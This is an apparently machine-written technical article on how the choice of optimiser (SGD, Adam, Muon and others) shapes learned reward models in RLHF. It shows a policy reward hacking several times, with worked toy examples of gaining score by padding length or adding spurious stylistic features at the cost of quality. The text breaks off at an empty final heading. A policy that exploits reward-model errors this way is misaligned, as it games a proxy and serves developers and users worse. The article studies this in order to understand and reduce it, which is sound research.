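# How the Choice of Optimiser Affects Learned Reward Models and Reward Hacking

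## Where the optimiser enters reward-model and policy training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, for tasks where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, chiefly to turn it into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. A second network, called the reward model, learns from comparisons to give each response a score. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score well.

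The reward model and the policy both learn through many small changes to their parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a network computes. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the rate at which the training loss would rise if each parameter increased. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Engineers mostly choose among optimisers such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon for speed, but different optimisers can produce different networks. Two reward models may rank the responses in every training comparison the same way but score other responses differently, and a policy trained to get high scores will produce responses outside those comparisons.

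### Fitting the reward model

For a prompt $x$, a rater (a person or, often, another AI system) looks at two responses and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The reward model gives each response a single number, $r(x,y)$. A formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons converts two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first response:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

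Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability averaged over the comparisons. Write $\Delta$ for the score gap $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$. The loss on one comparison is then $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. With equal scores it is about 0.69; a gap of 2 in favour of the preferred response brings it down to 0.13, and a gap of 4 to 0.02. It never reaches zero, so training goes on widening the gaps even after the model ranks every pair correctly. The gradient has a simple form,

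$$-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla\Delta,$$

so a badly ranked pair pulls hard on the parameters and a well-ranked one hardly at all. This vector is what the optimiser receives.

The loss depends only on score differences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. This does no harm when a single reward model trains a policy, because the scores of all responses to the prompt shift by the same amount. It is more troublesome that the loss also doesn't determine how the model ranks responses outside the data.

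### Training the policy on the scores

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy $\pi$ changes. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) work by sampling. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the gradient then favours responses that beat some baseline score. An optimiser such as Adam turns that gradient into parameter changes, just as in the first stage. PPO and Adam do different jobs, though the literature sometimes calls both of them "optimizers".

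The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want, such as answers that help people. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while performance on the true objective stalls or falls. Eisenstein and colleagues trace it to errors in the reward model, which become more likely as policy training shifts the reward model's inputs away from its training data. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward has improved at the task it was given, but that task was the wrong one. His examples are verbose, confident answers that help nobody, and repetitions of rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that raise the score.

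Suppose raters want correct answers, and in the comparisons they judged, the correct answer was usually also the longer one. Correctness is then a core feature, the property the raters want rewarded, while length is a spurious feature, because it predicts their choices in the data but is not what they want. Spurious features also occur outside language models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) mentions the imprint a particular scanner leaves on medical images, which can predict a diagnosis in one set of scans and fail to in the next.

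### Many reward models fit the same comparisons

Suppose a toy reward model has two weights, one on correctness (0 or 1) and one on length in hundreds of words. In its only training comparison, a correct answer of 300 words is preferred to a wrong one of 100. Weights of 2 on correctness and 0 on length give a score gap of 2, as do weights of 0 on correctness and 1 on length, so the loss is 0.13 in both cases. If the two models then score a correct answer of 100 words and a wrong one of 500, the correctness model gives them 2 and 0, while the length model gives them 1 and 5. A policy trained on the length model can raise its reward just by writing more, and no measurement on the original comparison would have revealed this.

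Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 performed almost identically on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 sampled responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. All the reward models in a group can also overrate the same poor response, and the researchers show a long-winded, irrelevant reply that every model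 in a group rated favourably.

More recent work, including *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), accepts that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee a well-behaved policy. However, Eisenstein and colleagues varied the random seed, not the optimiser. Their result shows that the same comparisons can produce different reward models, but not how much changing the optimiser would affect which one is learned.

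An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The arithmetic of a single step shows where this bias comes from.

### The update rules

In the table, $g$ is the gradient for a parameter $\theta$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the overall size of a step. The last column gives the ratio of the movements of two parameters with gradients 1 and 0.01.

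| Optimiser | Update | Movement for gradients 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$ | 100 : 1 |
| Sign descent | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | 1 : 1 |
| Adam | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$ | about 1 : 1 on the first step |
| AdamW | $\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\omega)\theta - \eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$ | as Adam, apart from the decay |
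| Muon | $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$ | acts on whole matrices |

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. It divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, which is called per-coordinate normalisation. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this so that on the first step $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals the size of $g$. Each parameter therefore moves by almost exactly $\eta$ on that step, whatever its gradient. The stability constant $\varepsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, prevents division by zero and matters only for gradients of about that size or smaller. Without the averaging and the constant, Adam becomes sign descent, which theorists often study in its place, as *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) does. But the two behave differently when a parameter's gradient alternates between 1 and −1. Sign descent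 takes a full step back and forth each time, while Adam's $m$ settles near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at each step to discourage large values. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient, so dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ weakens the decay for parameters with large gradients. AdamW applies the decay separately, at the same rate $\omega$ for all parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against plain Adam for language models for this reason. In descriptions of language-model training, "Adam" often means AdamW.

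To see what the ratio does to a reward model, change the toy example. Let correctness reach the model only as a faint internal signal, which differs by 0.02 between the two training responses, while length differs by 2. With both weights at zero the score gap is zero, $\sigma$ is one half, and the gradients are −1 for length and −0.01 for the signal. One SGD step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives weights of 0.1 and 0.001. Sign descent gives 0.1 and 0.1. Either model ranks the training pair correctly. But under SGD's weights a hundred extra words are worth as much as 100 units of the correctness signal, and under sign descent's weights only one unit. With a single comparison in the data, further steps never alter these ratios. (Theorems about margins carry the reasoning over to many comparisons.)

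The optimiser determines how a model divides its reliance between strong and faint signals, regardless of which is the core feature. Adam is therefore not always the better choice. If the faint signal is spurious, perhaps a stock phrase, and the strong one is what the raters want, sign descent gives the spurious feature too much weight.

Muon takes a different route. Most parameters in a language model belong to matrices, and a singular value decomposition, $G = USV^\top$, splits the gradient of a matrix (with momentum, again a running accumulation) into separate directions, each with a strength in $S$. Muon discards the strengths and keeps $UV^\top$, so that every direction present in the gradient moves equally. This is a different operation from equalising the entries. Consider

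$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has two directions with strengths 1 and 0.01. SGD preserves that ratio. Sign descent replaces every entry by 1, and the resulting matrix has lost the weak direction altogether. Muon's update is the identity matrix, in which both directions have strength 1. An exact decomposition at each step would cost too much, so implementations approximate it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication known as Newton-Schulz iterations.

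The final layer of a scalar reward model is a single row of weights. Because a row has just one direction, applying Muon there would only rescale the gradient, leaving its entries in the same proportions as under SGD. Any distinctive effect of Muon on the reward model must therefore come from the earlier layers.

### Do optimisers change the solution or only the speed?

For a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the optimiser affects only how quickly training reaches that point. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have wrongly assumed the same of neural networks. A network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers take different routes among them. The architecture fixes which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser, data and rest of the training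 recipe determine which of those training can reach. For example, recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, can in principle carry out any computation. But some computations may lie beyond regions where the gradient vanishes, so gradient training would not find them.

In their main experiment, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how parameters interact. They tuned each optimiser separately and started all three networks from identical parameters. The network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions. In a related test that presented digits in pairs, the network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate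 did not help. The paper also describes a rule that scales each update by the size of the weight, which keeps small weights small and makes the finished network sparse but slows training.

Pascanu and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that anything an optimiser achieves might also be achieved by reparameterising the model. They accept this, but reply that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change the update rule and not the architecture. People who train reward models are usually in this position. The second objection is that researchers shouldn't build in biases by hand at all, and they reply that every default optimiser already has some. The experiments are slight evidence, since the networks are tiny, none of the tasks involves preferences, and the researchers themselves compare their examples to thought experiments. The results make it hard to maintain that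 optimisers affect only speed, but they don't indicate how large the effect would be in a reward model.

### Why the choice is open again

For most of a decade, the choice of optimiser was rarely a practical question because almost everyone used Adam or AdamW. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do We Need Adam?* that reinforcement learning for language models largely inherited AdamW from earlier stages of training. Muon, a newer optimiser, has since reached AdamW's final loss with roughly 52% of the computation at billion-parameter scale, according to results cited in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

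Large developers have adopted Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports using it for most parameters of both models in the series, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion, citing faster convergence and greater stability. DeepSeek-AI keeps AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head and the normalisation weights, with a stability constant of $10^{-20}$, far below the usual default. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) retains Muon and applies it to each attention head's query weights separately, a variant it also attributes to GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

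These are mainly decisions about pretraining. Whether Muon's advantage carries over to fine-tuning is less clear. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW for supervised fine-tuning of models with 1.2 billion parameters. In the runs with the most pretraining data, models pretrained with Muon scored 33.8 on grade-school mathematics when fine-tuned with Muon and 30.8 when fine-tuned with AdamW. Models pretrained with AdamW scored 26.4 and 27.8 respectively, a difference within the spread between seeds. So the effect of the fine-tuning optimiser may depend on which optimiser was used in pretraining, and reward models are themselves initialised from pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from a shared pretraining run agreed more than those from separate runs, which hints that the pretraining optimiser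 could matter at least as much as the one used to fit the preferences.

For tasks without a mechanical check, DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped scalar reward models and had the policy network itself judge responses against written rubrics. They used reinforcement learning to improve its judging alongside its other abilities. Because the judge and the policy share parameters, an experimenter cannot vary the judge's optimiser while holding the policy's fixed.

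### Three separate claims

The statement that optimisers affect reward hacking bundles together claims that need different evidence:

1. The optimiser changes the reward model. Fitted to the same comparisons with the same success, different rules leave models that score unfamiliar responses differently.
2. The optimiser changes the policy's path. With the reward held fixed, different rules move different parameters, or arrive at different behaviour.
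3. One of those changes alters reward hacking, so that the proxy reward and the true objective part company sooner, later or in another manner.

Few studies directly compare optimisers on reward models. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a reward-modelling method run first with SGD and then with Adam. Adam improved the results but reduced the method's advantage over competing methods. These results concern the reward model's performance and give little evidence about what it had learned to reward.

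There is more evidence on how the optimiser affects the policy. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain SGD matched or beat AdamW in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code while changing a far smaller share of the parameters. Their rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so there was no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. SGD also needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW, and comparing a well-tuned optimiser with a badly tuned one mostly measures the tuning.

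Neither of the first two claims implies the third. A reward model that overweights length does little damage if the KL penalty keeps responses near their original length, and two policies that take different paths during training may still learn the same flawed behaviour. No published study appears to have varied the reward model's optimiser and then measured reward hacking in a policy trained on the result. Lambert lists "changing optimizers" among the remedies for over-optimisation, but the paper he cites for it is about constrained RLHF, which changes the policy's training objective rather than replacing Adam with SGD or Muon.

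## Which linear reward model gradient descent and Adam select

Theorists have proved that the optimiser changes the reward model in one simple case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and some choice of weights ranks every training comparison correctly. Gradient descent (SGD with the whole data set in each step) and Adam then move toward different weights, and mathematicians can calculate both in advance.

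Real reward models are partly linear. Lambert describes the usual construction, in which a small linear head turns the language model's final hidden state, a list of numbers called activations, into a single score. If developers freeze the language model and train only the head, the reward model is linear in the parameters being trained. Developers more often train the whole network. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that its linear theory still applies to the last layer of a deep network if the features feeding that layer stop changing and allow perfect ranking of the training data.

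### Comparisons as logistic regression

Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the features of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let the score be $r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The score gap in a comparison is then

$$\Delta = w\cdot\phi(x,y^+) - w\cdot\phi(x,y^-) = w\cdot z, \qquad z = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-),$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss over $n$ comparisons becomes

$$L(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-w\cdot z_i}\big).$$

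This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The inputs are the feature differences $z$ (preferred minus rejected), and the outcome is always "yes". *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes linear features to Springall in 1973 and the logistic-regression view to Bockenholt in 1988.

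A constant added to every score cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so the model needs no intercept. Soudry and colleagues' theorem assumes a model without one, which restricts ordinary classifiers but not this model. Features that depend only on the prompt, such as the topic of a question, also cancel. They are the same for both responses, so their entries in $z$ are zero and their weights receive no gradient under any optimiser.

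### Why only the direction settles

If some weights $w^*$ rank every pair correctly, so that $w^*\cdot z_i > 0$ for all $i$, the data are called linearly separable. Scaling up $w^*$ then widens every score gap and always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

Soudry and colleagues make this precise with a short argument. At any weights $w$,

$$w^*\cdot\nabla L(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i}\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot z_i)\big)\,(w^*\cdot z_i).$$

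Every term in the sum is positive, so the gradient is never zero and gradient descent never stops updating the weights. With a small enough learning rate, the loss falls towards zero while the weights grow without limit.

Only the direction $w/\|w\|$ can converge, and it alone determines which of two responses scores higher. The length of $w$ still matters when the policy trains. Multiplying all scores by $c$ has the same effect on the policy's objective as dividing the KL coefficient $\lambda$ by $c$, so training the reward model for longer can weaken the KL penalty unless the developer rescales the scores. A weaker penalty lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors more, but it doesn't change those errors.

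Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) remark in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that separability is easy to satisfy when there are at least as many features as examples. But preference data may not be separable, because raters disagree. If two raters judge the same pair in opposite ways, the data contain both $z$ and $-z$, and no weights rank both correctly. With enough disagreement, the loss has a single finite minimum, and since the loss is convex, any optimiser that converges to the minimum gives the same model. The theorems below therefore concern reward models flexible enough to fit every comparison, including the raters' mistakes. A linear head on a few thousand activations will seldom fit every comparison in a large data set, though a fully trained network might.

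### Three measures of margin

A small example, invented for illustration, shows how much freedom separable data leave. Take two comparisons with three features:

$$z_1 = (2,1,0), \qquad z_2 = (2,0,1).$$

In both comparisons, the preferred response scores two units higher on feature 1. It also scores one unit higher on feature 2 in the first comparison and on feature 3 in the second. The weights $(1,0,0)$, $(4,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ all rank both pairs correctly.

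The margin of a set of weights is the smallest score gap divided by a norm of the weights,

$$\gamma_p(w) = \frac{\min_i\, w\cdot z_i}{\|w\|_p}.$$

Dividing by the norm ensures that scaling up the weights doesn't increase the margin. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Bold marks the largest margin that any weights achieve under each norm.

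| Weights | Smallest gap | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 9 | 1.5 | **2.12** | 2.25 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | **3** |

### Gradient descent and the Euclidean margin

Gradient descent ends up at the $\ell_2$ winner. Soudry and colleagues proved this for any linearly separable data set, any starting point and any constant learning rate below a threshold that depends on the data. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss is. The weights then follow

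$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot z_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ is the solution of a support vector machine, an older method of classification that looks for the widest gap between classes. Nobody asked gradient descent to maximise a margin: neither the norm nor the constraint appears in the loss.

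This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the gaps are large, a pair with gap $\Delta$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-\Delta}$, so a pair with a gap of 5 contributes roughly 150 times as much as one with a gap of 10. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest gaps matter, and the weights become a positive combination of their $z$ vectors. In the example, both pairs are among these and contribute equally, so the direction is $z_1 + z_2 = (4,1,1)$. Feature 1 gets a weight of 4 because it is twice as large as the others and appears in both pairs.

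Repetition, on the other hand, has no effect on the limit. If the data held a hundred copies of the first comparison and one of the second, the first step from zero would go along $(202,100,1)$, heavily favouring feature 2 over feature 3. The constraints $w\cdot z_i\ge1$ would be unchanged, though, and so would the final direction of $(4,1,1)$. (Gradient descent approaches it very slowly, and real training may stop long before.)

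Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to a family of optimisers. Steepest descent under a given norm chooses the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, measured in that norm. Under the $\ell_2$ norm this is gradient descent. Under the $\ell_1$ norm it is coordinate descent, which can change one weight at a time, and under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it moves every weight by the same amount, as sign descent does. They proved that, for the exponential loss $e^{-\Delta}$ and bounded step sizes, steepest descent under any norm reaches the largest margin under that norm. The three rows of the table are therefore the limits of these three optimisers, and coordinate descent's limit gives zero weight to features 2 and 3.

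Soudry and colleagues trained a toy classifier with Adam and found that it did not converge to the $\ell_2$ direction, but they had no formula for the direction it took instead. Gunasekar and colleagues studied AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that divides each update by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. On separable data those sums stay finite, so the early gradients keep affecting the updates, and the final direction can depend on the starting point and the learning rate.

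### Adam and the largest-entry margin

Adam forgets old gradients, because it keeps a running average where AdaGrad keeps a sum. Zhang and colleagues used this to show that Adam reaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin. Their theorem covers linear models under the logistic or exponential loss, with these assumptions:

- The data are linearly separable, and each step uses all of them.
- The stability constant $\varepsilon$ is zero.
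- The learning rate never rises and tends to zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. A further technical condition holds for rates that fall as $t^{-a}$ with $0<a\le1$.
- Adam's average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as its average of gradients, as in the usual settings.
- No entry of the gradient is zero at the start. (A feature of the prompt alone would break this rule, harmlessly, since its weight never needs to move.)

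Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero matters because the theorem concerns infinitely long training, during which the gradients shrink below any positive constant. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, describe both limits: Adam maximises the $\ell_\infty$ margin when $\varepsilon=0$ and, eventually, the $\ell_2$ margin for any $\varepsilon>0$.

Zhang and colleagues checked their theorem on 50 random points in 50 dimensions with random labels. After a million steps, gradient descent with and without momentum approached the maximum $\ell_2$ margin, while Adam approached the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin, whether $\varepsilon$ was zero or $10^{-8}$. They had generated ten data sets and kept the one on which the two solutions differed most, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but is little evidence of its usual size.

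The learning-rate assumption has since come under scrutiny. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that Adam's margin can depend on the schedule. In a linear model the $\ell_\infty$ result holds for decaying learning rates. For a constant rate they prove it only if the gradient settles into a fixed direction in which every entry is nonzero. (In networks more than two layers deep, a constant rate can leave Adam without any general margin to maximise.)

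### Why sign-like steps lead there

Here is the core of the proof for sign descent with the exponential loss, $L(w)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-w\cdot z_i}$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, and let $u$ be weights that achieve it with no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. Let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ at $w$.

Since $u\cdot z_i\ge\gamma$ for every pair, $-u\cdot g \ge \gamma L$. And since no entry of $u$ exceeds 1, $-u\cdot g$ is at most $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries. Hence

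$$\|g\|_1 \ge \gamma L.$$

A sign step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g\|_1$, which is at least a fraction $\eta\gamma$ of its current value. After steps of total size $S$, the loss has shrunk by a factor of at least about $e^{\gamma S}$. The worst-ranked pair alone contributes $e^{-\min_i w\cdot z_i}/n$ to the loss, so the smallest score gap must have reached about $\gamma S$, up to a constant. No weight has moved further than $S$. The $\ell_\infty$ margin is the smallest score gap divided by the largest absolute weight, so it approaches $\gamma$, its maximum by definition.

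The approximation errors in this argument grow with the sum of the squared step sizes. They become negligible compared with $S$ if the learning rate tends to zero, which is one reason for assuming that it does.

For Adam, Zhang and colleagues also had to show that its steps come to resemble sign steps. With a shrinking learning rate, the gradient changes little over the span of Adam's memory, so $m$ stays close to $g$ and $\sqrt v$ stays close to the size of $g$. Their ratio is therefore near 1 or −1. But when an entry of the gradient passes through zero, small errors in $m$ and $v$ make the ratio unpredictable. They handle this case with a bound that takes account of the entry's earlier values.

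The three-feature example doesn't need this theory. Every entry of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is zero or positive, so each step increases all three weights, and sign descent increases them equally. Starting from zero, it moves along $(1,1,1)$ from the first step. Gradient descent also keeps a fixed direction from the first step, $(4,1,1)$, because the two pairs always have equal loss.

Many different weight vectors may attain the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin, so the theorem may not determine how much weight a spurious feature receives. As another illustration, consider the comparisons $(1,0)$ and $(2,3)$, where feature 1 is quality and feature 2 is length. Quality alone ranks both pairs correctly. With a weight of 1 on quality, any weight on length between $-1/3$ and 1 gives the same $\ell_\infty$ margin, so the theorem leaves the length weight undetermined. Gradient descent drives length's share of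 the weight to zero. Sign descent ends at $(1,1)$, because the second pair always supplies some gradient in favour of length and sign descent ignores the gradient's size. The condition that Gronich and Vardi impose for constant learning rates fails in this example, because the length entry of the gradient vanishes relative to the quality entry. Adam's final weights may therefore depend on its memory and its learning rate.

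### Spectral descent and Muon

Muon updates whole matrices, so a theorem about it needs a model with a matrix of weights. In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) study linear classifiers with several classes, where each class has its own row of weights. They assume separable data, full-batch steps and a decaying learning rate, and prove that sign descent and Adam (again with $\varepsilon=0$) maximise the margin relative to the matrix's largest entry. They also prove that spectral descent, which replaces the gradient $USV^\top$ with $UV^\top$, maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the weight matrix's largest singular value.

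The proof does not cover Muon's momentum or its approximate decomposition. With only one comparison, each rule's limit has the same direction as its first step. So if the feature differences formed the two-by-two matrix from the earlier example, each rule would end up selecting weights in the direction of its update in that example.

A scalar reward model's head has a single row of weights, so spectral descent only rescales the gradient there. Spectral descent therefore maximises the $\ell_2$ margin and selects $(4,1,1)$, as gradient descent does.

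### Which model can a policy exploit?

To see how the two comparisons relate to reward hacking, suppose feature 1 is quality, the core feature, and features 2 and 3 are spurious, for example length and a confident tone. Raters preferred the better response each time, and it happened to be longer in one comparison and more confident in the other.

Now suppose the policy can rewrite a response so that its features change by $(-1,+2,0)$: one unit less quality, two units more length. The score changes by

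$$(4,1,1)\cdot(-1,2,0) = -2 \quad\text{under gradient descent's weights, and}\quad (1,1,1)\cdot(-1,2,0) = +1 \quad\text{under Adam's.}$$

The policy gains from the rewrite only if Adam trained the reward model.

Gradient descent's model can still be exploited. Four units of length offset the loss of one unit of quality, so a rewrite of $(-1,+5,0)$ scores +1. Padding that leaves quality unchanged raises the score under both models. The optimiser changes how much length a policy must add to make up for lost quality, and whether the policy can add the larger amount depends on the responses it can write and on the KL penalty.

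With the names exchanged, the verdict reverses. Let feature 1 be the spurious one, a habit of style that accompanied the preferred response both times, and let features 2 and 3 be two aspects of quality, each of which decided one comparison. A rewrite of $(+0.5,-1,0)$ adds a little of the habit and removes one unit of real quality:

$$(4,1,1)\cdot(0.5,-1,0) = +1, \qquad (1,1,1)\cdot(0.5,-1,0) = -0.5.$$

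This time gradient descent's model rewards the damage and Adam's penalises it, even though the numbers in the training data are the same as before. As in the one-step example with strong and faint signals, the optimiser affects only which kind of spurious feature the model overrates. Under gradient descent, the model overrates strong features that recur across the hardest comparisons, while under Adam it overrates weak or scattered ones. To say which optimiser is safer, we would need to know which kind of spurious feature is more common in preference data.

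### The answer depends on the coordinates

The reward model Adam selects also depends on how the features are represented, even when changing the representation doesn't change which reward functions the model can express.

Take a single comparison with $z=(3,1)$. Gradient descent selects the direction $(3,1)$ and Adam selects $(1,1)$. Now describe the same responses in coordinates turned by 45 degrees, using the scaled sum and difference of the two features:

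$$z' = \Big(\frac{3+1}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{1-3}{\sqrt2}\Big) \approx (2.83,\,-1.41).$$

Gradient descent's new weights are proportional to $z'$, and converting them back to the original features gives $(3,1)$ again. Adam's new weights are proportional to $(1,-1)$, which convert back to $(1,0)$. Adam therefore weights the two original features equally when trained on them directly, but gives the second no weight when trained on the new features. A rewrite that changes the original features by $(-1,+2)$ would gain a point under the weights $(1,1)$ and lose one under $(1,0)$.

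Gradient descent and Adam respond differently to a rotation of the features, but both are sensitive to the features' units. If a change of units makes a feature's values $c$ times larger, then for a single comparison gradient descent's effective weight on the underlying quantity grows by a factor of $c^2$ and Adam's by a factor of $c$. Recording length in words rather than hundreds of words would therefore multiply length's influence by 10,000 under gradient descent and by 100 under Adam. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes more generally that a statement about an optimiser's implicit bias is incomplete without the parametrisation and the conventions for normalising it.

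In a reward model, the coordinates are the activations of a pretrained network, and a property such as length may occupy one activation or be spread over many. Suppose two responses differ in length by 1 on a single activation, and in quality by 0.1 on each of 100 other activations. Gradient descent weights each activation by its difference, so length and quality both contribute 1 to the score gap. Adam weights all the activations equally, so length contributes 1 and quality contributes 10. If length were spread over the 100 activations and quality occupied one, length would contribute ten times as much as quality under Adam. The worked example with separate axes for quality and length is therefore a poor guide to an actual model until someone has checked how its network represents those properties.

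*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains the difference through symmetry in models whose weight matrix is a product of two others, $W=UV^\top$. Rotating both factors by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves the product unchanged, because $(UQ)(VQ)^\top = UV^\top$. Singh calls this freedom a gauge, a term from physics. Under gradient descent, a model that starts from rotated factors follows the same path, only rotated, and computes the same function at every step. Adam does not preserve this symmetry, because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries before rotating gives a different result from rotating first. The only exceptions are reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign. The gauge is internal to the factored model, whereas the 45-degree turn above acts on the features, but Adam's entrywise squaring breaks both symmetries.

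Singh turns this into a test for optimisers that amount to steepest descent under a norm. Such an optimiser respects the gauge if rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm. Gradient descent and Muon pass because their norms depend only on the matrix's singular values. Adam fails because rotation can change its norm, which is the size of the matrix's largest entry.

In the main experiment, nine optimisers had to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. At their best learning rates, every run of the four optimisers that respect rotations came closer to the true matrix than any run of the five that work entry by entry. The gap was narrow, with a relative error of 0.313 for the worst run in the first group and 0.337 for the best in the second, although Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate that fitted the measurements.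 Respecting rotations does not by itself determine which solution an optimiser reaches. Muon, which respects them, recovered the matrix poorly at its fastest workable learning rate, and sign descent with momentum, which works entry by entry, recovered it almost perfectly when the learning rate fell slowly enough.

A variant of Adam that divides the whole update by one shared number, instead of one per parameter, behaved much like gradient descent. As Singh moved step by step from ordinary Adam to this variant, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201. This suggests that per-coordinate normalisation causes Adam's higher error, rather than momentum or adaptive step sizes as such. The variant would also be a useful control for comparing optimisers on reward models, since it keeps most of Adam but removes the dependence on coordinates.

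These matrix problems use a squared loss and involve no raters, but the same symmetry exists inside the networks from which developers build reward models. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each attention head compares tokens using only the product of two weight matrices. The symmetry also exists in LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method that learns a correction to the weights as a product of two thin matrices. Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each head. Under gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent apart from rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their attention products differed by 56% in relative distance. This distance is between weights, and the difference in outputs need not be equally large. Still, the result shows that an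 arbitrary choice of coordinates can affect what Adam learns, even when it does not change the starting model's behaviour.

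## How stopping time, batch size and the stability constant change Adam's preference

The proof that Adam maximises the $\ell_\infty$ margin assumes endless training, a gradient computed from the whole data set at every step, a stability constant of zero, and comparisons that some linear model ranks perfectly. Real reward-model training breaks most of these assumptions. Theorists have disagreed most about the stability constant, but gradient noise and training length probably matter more for reward models.

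### Two proofs with opposite answers

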